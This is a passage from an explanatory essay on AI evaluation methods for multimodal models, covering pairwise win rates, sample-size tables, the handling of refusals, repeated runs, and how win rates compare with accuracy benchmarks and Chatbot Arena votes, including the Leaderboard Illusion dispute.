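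A paired analysis requires the verdict on each task, not just the published totals. Claude 3 Opus and Yi-VL-Plus won 265 and 264 tasks, but the totals don't show whether they won mostly the same ones. Stanford AIMS's *WildVision-Bench* page has a table of verdicts for 22 models on all 500 tasks, which makes the comparison possible. Other benchmark designers could publish the same kind of table with almost no extra work.

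### How many tasks are enough

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many tasks it takes to tell apart two models that were each compared with the same reference model. They count a task as informative if the two models received different verdicts. The table shows the number required for an 80 percent chance of detecting the better model, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Split between the two models on informative tasks | Informative tasks needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
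|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75–25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

In the text study, the share of tasks that were informative was highest with o3 Mini as the reference, at 61 percent, and lowest with o3, at 45 percent. The total number of tasks is the number of informative tasks divided by this share, so 617 informative tasks at 61 percent gives 617 / 0.61, or 1,012.

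These numbers assume that the designer predicted which model would be better and tested only for that. Without such a prediction, detecting a 55–45 split takes about 780 informative tasks instead of 617, or roughly 1,280 to 1,740 tasks in all.

The study also counts a task as informative when two models both beat the reference but by different margins. With plain wins and losses, typically no more than about half of the tasks are informative. In a set of 500, that is at most about 250 tasks, enough to reliably detect a split of about 58 to 42, or a gap of roughly 8 points between the two models' win rates. Many of the gaps that designers report between neighbouring models are smaller.

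A test that uses the size of the margins needs somewhat fewer tasks. When 54 percent of tasks are informative, the basic test needs 1,143 tasks to detect a 55–45 split. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated from a simulation that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger differences, needs 930. But the Wilcoxon test relies on stronger assumptions, including that the steps between verdicts are comparable in size.

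Comparing a tested model with the reference model itself takes fewer tasks, because every task without a tie is informative. The total needed is then close to the 617 in the first row, and WildVision-Bench's 500 tasks fall a little short of it. ProBench's 3,000 single-exchange tasks are more than enough to detect a 55–45 split, but not to settle every close result. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate of 50.58 percent corresponds to a rating of 1118, with an interval of 1110 to 1128 that includes GPT-4o's 1114.

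### Refusals and failed outputs

Sometimes a model refuses a request, returns nothing or stops in the middle of a sentence. Before seeing the results, the designer needs to decide how to count these cases. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 500 requests and wins 240 of the remaining 460. Its win rate is 52.2 percent if the designer drops the refusals and 48.0 percent if they count as losses. Dropping refusals rewards a model for declining the requests it would have handled badly.

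It is better to keep refusals in the test and let the judge compare them with the reference answer like any other response. A refusal isn't always the worse answer. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a user asked GPT-4V whether architectural plans complied with the Ontario building code. GPT-4V declined to check and advised consulting a licensed architect or a building-code consultant. Lu and colleagues list this as a failure, but a confident wrong answer could have done the user more harm. If both models refuse, the natural verdict is a tie.

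It also helps to report the share of refusals separately, as Chou and colleagues do for VisionArena. Two models can have the same win rate even though one refuses 8 percent of requests and the other writes weaker answers, and these problems need different fixes.

If a request fails because the connection drops or the service is overloaded, the designer can send it again, up to a limit that is the same for every model. If a model keeps returning empty or cut-off text under its normal settings, that text should count as its answer, because users would get the same result. If the judge doesn't return a usable verdict, the designer can run the judge again. If that fails too, a person can judge the pair, or the designer can remove the task for every model so that they are all still tested on the same tasks.

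### Repeated runs

Many models give different answers when they receive the same request twice, so part of a win rate's uncertainty comes from the answers and not the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates these two sources. If the designer runs the tested model k times on each of n tasks and averages the results, the standard error is:

SE = √((task variance + answer variance / k) / n)

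Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of winning on half of the tasks and a 20 percent chance on the other half. The task variance is then 0.09 and the answer variance 0.16. With 500 tasks and one run, the standard error is 2.2 points. A second run lowers it to 1.8, and ten runs lower it to 1.5. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 1.3 points, because they don't reduce the variation between tasks. Running 1,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is lower than running 500 tasks twice and requires the same number of verdicts.

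New tasks are therefore a better use of the judging budget than extra runs, if the designer can get them. Extra runs are useful when good tasks are scarce or the model's answers vary a lot. The designer should average the runs, since reporting the best of several would inflate the win rate. The average still depends on one stored set of reference answers. If the reference model happened to answer some tasks unusually badly, every tested model benefits, however many times it runs.

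A designer could also reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends collecting repeated answers but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variation. If users normally get the model at a higher temperature, the low-temperature win rate is more precise but doesn't measure the model as they use it.

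## How win rates compare with accuracy scores and users' votes

A model with a win rate usually also has scores on accuracy benchmarks, and often a place on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The three measures' rankings match only in part, so developers can't simply use the cheapest measure.

### What accuracy scores leave out

An open-ended request leaves the assistant to decide what to mention, in what order and in what tone. In one Creation-MMBench task, the assistant acts as a tour guide and uses a map of Barcelona's sights to plan two days for admirers of Gaudí's buildings. Fang and colleagues describe two answers that both got full marks for the facts in the image, so a quiz about the map might have scored the two models equally. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answer because it had a clearer schedule and a more sensible arrangement.

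Real users' requests call for similar choices. In the diary study *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people used an assistant called VisionPal. One participant, an artist, wanted to know how sighted people would see his clay pieces. He asked about details such as the size of a mug's handle compared with its body and whether a piece looked "functional". Another participant preferred quick answers when asking quick questions.

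Users may also need advice on what to do next. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, collected about 4,200 long answers to 600 such questions from human experts and six models. The answers also contained explanations and suggestions, which a judge who compares whole answers can credit.

Win rates also depend on knowledge that an accuracy benchmark could test. In a software task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B mistook a swimlane diagram, which shows who does each step of a process, for a data flow diagram. The judge rated GPT-4o's answer much better, mainly because of that mistake. Win rates and accuracy scores should therefore be related, though not closely.

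### Comparing the rankings

Fang and colleagues compared their pairwise results with each model's average on the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public table of results that come mostly from accuracy benchmarks. These are some of the models:

| Model | Average accuracy score | Reward against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 77.0 | −12.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.1 | −5.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 73.4 | +4.48 |
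| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | −15.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 | −13.56 |

InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, an open model, had the highest average accuracy but lost to GPT-4o. The judge preferred GPT-4o's answer in 479 of 1,530 verdicts and InternVL2.5-78B-MPO's in 134, with 917 ties.

The published figures give a Spearman correlation of .65 across the 17 models with both scores, and .89 among the 12 open models. Most of the disagreement is therefore between open and proprietary models, with the open ones ranking higher on accuracy than in pairwise comparisons. The open models' developers may have concentrated on public benchmarks, or the proprietary models may be better at creative writing.

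The choice of judge may also partly explain the mismatch between accuracy and pairwise results. GPT-4o mini ranks 16th of the 17 models on accuracy but sixth in the pairwise comparisons, where GPT-4o, from the same family, was both judge and reference. Without GPT-4o mini, the correlation rises to .76.

Fang and colleagues also compared their ranking with individual benchmarks. They report low correlations with MathVista (mathematics in images), AI2D (science diagrams) and OCRBench (reading text), and somewhat higher ones with MMMU and MM-Vet. They suggest the correlations are higher for MMMU and MM-Vet because both include some creative work, such as MMMU's section on art and design. This is not a very convincing explanation for MMMU, whose questions are mostly multiple-choice.

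A high average accuracy score was not enough to predict which model would win on creative tasks. All these results are for models released by early 2025, and newer models may differ.

### Predicting users' votes

Lu and colleagues built WildVision-Bench partly to predict the ranking on WildVision-Arena without waiting for votes. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of .94. Of the other benchmarks they compared with the votes, MM-Vet matched the votes most closely, followed by MMMU and MMStar. For the 19 models whose Arena, WildVision-Bench and MMMU scores they published, the correlation with the votes works out at .95 for WildVision-Bench and .81 for MMMU. Much of the difference comes from one model, CogVLM, which ranked eighth of the 19 in the votes and 18th on MMMU. Without it, MMMU's correlation is .90.

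WildVision-Bench had two advantages in this comparison. Its tasks came from the same site as the votes, so they reflected the same users' interests. The models also differed widely in strength, with Elo ratings from 827 to 1235, so almost any sensible test would reproduce much of their ranking.

Chou and colleagues provided a harder test when they compared WildVision-Bench and their own VisionArena-Bench with Chatbot Arena's image leaderboard. By October 2024 that leaderboard had more than 100,000 votes, compared with about 8,000 on WildVision-Arena. Chou and colleagues report these correlations for 16 models:

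| Measure | VisionArena-Bench | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | .973 | .802 |
| Kendall's tau | .897 | .692 |

Based on Kendall's tau, VisionArena-Bench put about 6 of the 120 pairs of models in the wrong order and WildVision-Bench about 18. This difference probably comes from the tasks rather than the reference models, because VisionArena-Bench had the same Spearman correlation when Claude-3-Sonnet, WildVision-Bench's reference, replaced GPT-4-Turbo. VisionArena-Bench's tasks came from Chatbot Arena, as did the votes in this comparison. Each benchmark predicts its own site's votes well, but that is weaker evidence that either would predict other users' preferences.

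A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that the scores match the share of users who prefer a model. For eight models, Chou and colleagues tested the same version in both settings and published the users' direct comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo. The table leaves out tied votes.

| Model | Share of votes won against GPT-4-Turbo | VisionArena-Bench score against GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 67.7 |
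| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 40.0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 31% | 23.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29% | 18.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 18.4 |
| Reka Core | 16% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 9.6 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties with GPT-4o for first place among users but scores 13 points lower with the GPT-4o judge. GPT-4o is the only one of the eight whose score is higher than its share of the votes. This is consistent with the judge favoring its own answers, but the votes cover more languages and a different mix of requests, and the benchmark's scores are fitted ratings instead of plain win rates. Some of the smaller gaps could be chance.

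A comparison that includes 2026 models shows that a demanding test of accuracy can also predict votes. In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models describe 1,038 detailed images, such as documents, charts and app screens. A language model then checked each description against about ten facts, about four of them essential. If the description got any essential fact wrong, it scored zero. Otherwise, its score was the share of the remaining facts it got right.

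This test ranked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, in exactly the same order as the votes on Chatbot Arena's image leaderboard, and the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of .916. Two older tests of image descriptions matched the votes much less well, and one, DOCCI, gave nearly the same score to models with very different ratings. The perfect match in order is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only five models and their scores were spread widely, from 12.6 points for GPT-4o to 60.8 for GPT-5.4. The result still suggests that some accuracy tests predict votes badly because they have become too easy.

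### How good a standard the votes are

These correlations matter only if the votes are worth predicting. Chou and colleagues had three experts, all doctoral students, judge 100 battles from the site. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with users 72 percent of the time and with each other 77 percent. With ties included, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. The experts' slightly lower agreement with users could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

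If every battle had one objectively better answer and people made mistakes independently, 77 percent agreement would mean each expert was right about 87 percent of the time. Users would then be right about 80 percent of the time. These estimates are rough because real disagreements are partly a matter of taste, but they suggest users were not much worse than the experts.

The aggregate results agree better. Chou and colleagues fitted ratings to four experts' judgements of 516 battles, and those ratings had a Spearman correlation of .87 with the ratings from user votes. Expert judgement is also a limited check, because an expert who spends a few minutes on someone else's request may accept the same plausible mistake that the user did.

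*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which could help them train models to win there. The researchers weren't disinterested, since they began the study after submitting an open model of their own, as they disclose in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

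The site's operator, Arena, replied that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It samples the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and the largest companies often have several of these models.

The two sides disagree most about how much private testing can inflate a rating. Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions, and limited votes give each rating a standard error of s points. The highest rating will exceed the true one by, on average:

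gain ≈ s × m(k)

Here m(k) is the average highest value in k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.9 for 20 draws and 2.2 for 50. The critics' simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 20 versions, which requires a standard error of about 54 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the critics had chosen the spread themselves and had not used the Bradley-Terry model. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

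If the gain comes from luck alone, Arena's estimate is more plausible. Between evenly matched models, a standard error of 54 points would mean each version had only about 40 votes. Arena also says the gain disappears as new votes come in. If the versions really differ, choosing the best can raise the rating by more, but in that case voters do prefer the chosen version.

The leaderboard can still mislead readers if the public gets a different version of a model from the one ranked. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality", while users of the released model were less impressed.

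Removing models from the site is another concern, because ratings depend on which opponents a model has faced. The Decoder reported that, by the critics' count, 205 of 243 models had been deactivated without explanation. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after the release.

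The critics found that training on the site's data could improve a model's performance by up to 112 percent. Arena also pointed out that this result came from Arena-Hard, not the live leaderboard. The result therefore doesn't show the same gain on the leaderboard, but it should worry designers of win-rate tests, because Arena-Hard is itself a win-rate test with an AI judge. A developer with enough data from the same source could more than double its score on such a test.

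*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the broader objection that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical requests, rather than performance in long, consequential tasks. Private testing and unequal access to data don't prove this, and voters would be unlikely to agree with experts so often if they responded only to persuasion. But Chou and colleagues describe their benchmark as a measure of preference, not factual accuracy, and recommend using it alongside tests of correctness.

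### What accuracy tests catch

Fluent answers can contain small errors that readers don't notice, and the people who depend most on an assistant may be least able to check. In Huh and colleagues' study, blind and low-vision people found both human and AI answers plausible, although the AI answers often contained invented visual details, especially when the image was blurry or irrelevant. In the diary study of VisionPal, 311 of the 549 answers that researchers checked were correct, or 57 percent. Participants most often asked for text or graphical information from an image, and of these 156 requests, 54 produced false information and 28 produced none. A win rate against another assistant would not have shown how often users received wrong answers.

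An answer can also win on one quality and lose on another. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) used an AI judge to compare six models' answers with and without an instruction to take on a persona, one quality at a time. Across the models, the judge preferred the persona answers more often for expert depth. But the persona answers won less than half the time on avoiding fabrication with every model. A single overall verdict would combine the gain and the loss, so a reader could not tell whether the model had become less reliable.

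Wei and colleagues' scoring is strict because one wrong digit in a financial table can make a description useless. They found that models got most individual facts right but were much less likely to get all the essential facts right. This is partly because small error rates compound. A model that gets each of four essential facts right 90 percent of the time, independently, will get all four right for only 66 percent of images. Their method may have its own bias, since the facts came from descriptions written by GPT, Gemini and Seed models, and Gemini and Seed models took the top places.

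Accuracy tests also show when both answers are bad. Users chose "both bad" in 19 percent of VisionArena's 30,000 battles (5,796) and in 29 percent of the battles about coding. The VisionArena-Bench judge can declare a tie, but it has no option for two bad answers. In one of the site's harder requests, a user uploaded a transit map and asked which line connects two stations. The correct answer was the ferry line, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each named a different wrong line. A judge comparing any two of these answers might prefer one for its confident description of the route.

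ProBench's reference model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored only 12.6 out of 100 on PerceptionRubrics. So a newer model could beat GPT-4o's descriptions most of the time and still get an essential fact wrong in many of the images.

Any average score can easily miss rare but serious failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 500 requests, a random set of 500 tasks has a 37 percent chance of containing no such mistake. If the mistake appears, it counts no more than any other loss. An ordinary accuracy benchmark has the same weakness, but designers can build a separate test from the dangerous cases. For example, they could use 500 photographs of poisonous mushrooms and count how often the model calls one edible. Even if it never does, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6 percent.

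### Preferences, task success and continued use

Users can still fail at a task when an assistant's answers are preferred or correct. A direct test would give people different assistants and measure how well they complete the same task. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) did this for programming, with 243 participants and models from four families. It compared participants' productivity with the models' benchmark scores and with signs of preference, such as how often programmers accepted suggestions or copied code. Benchmark scores and signs of preference related to productivity differently, so neither can automatically replace a direct measure of it.

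People may also prefer a less effective way of working. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants worked with different AI partners on a decision-making task, and the partners' measured productivity did not strongly predict which ones people preferred. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), video annotators performed better with AI help, but after trying both methods they preferred manual work in several respects. The researchers suggest that incentives could matter, since the method that suits a worker doesn't necessarily produce the best annotations.

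Judges' choices also depend on the question they are asked. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3 percent of comparisons, but said they would sooner like or endorse it in 60.4 percent. If users value authenticity in the long run, asking only which answer they prefer now could miss that.

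Companies can measure continued use, which is closer to what they want to know, by randomly assigning users to different versions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports such an experiment with a chatbot tuned on signals from users' behaviour, with more than 4,000 users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the share who returned within a week rose by 2.6. Time spent in active conversation did not change.

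*SkillChain* (2026) applies the same idea to an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about images. Its developers used an AI judge, but they also measured how many users returned, how many read to the end of an answer, and how long users stayed on the page. These measures can mislead too. A shopper may stay longer because the answer is useful or because the price is hard to find, and someone who got what they needed may have no reason to return.

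None of these studies tested whether models with higher win rates on image tasks help people complete more of them. Researchers could test this by giving people a practical job, such as repairing the old bicycle from MLLM-Bench, and randomly assigning each person one of several assistants with known win rates. They could record whether the bicycle was rideable, how long the repair took and whether the person chose to use the assistant again.
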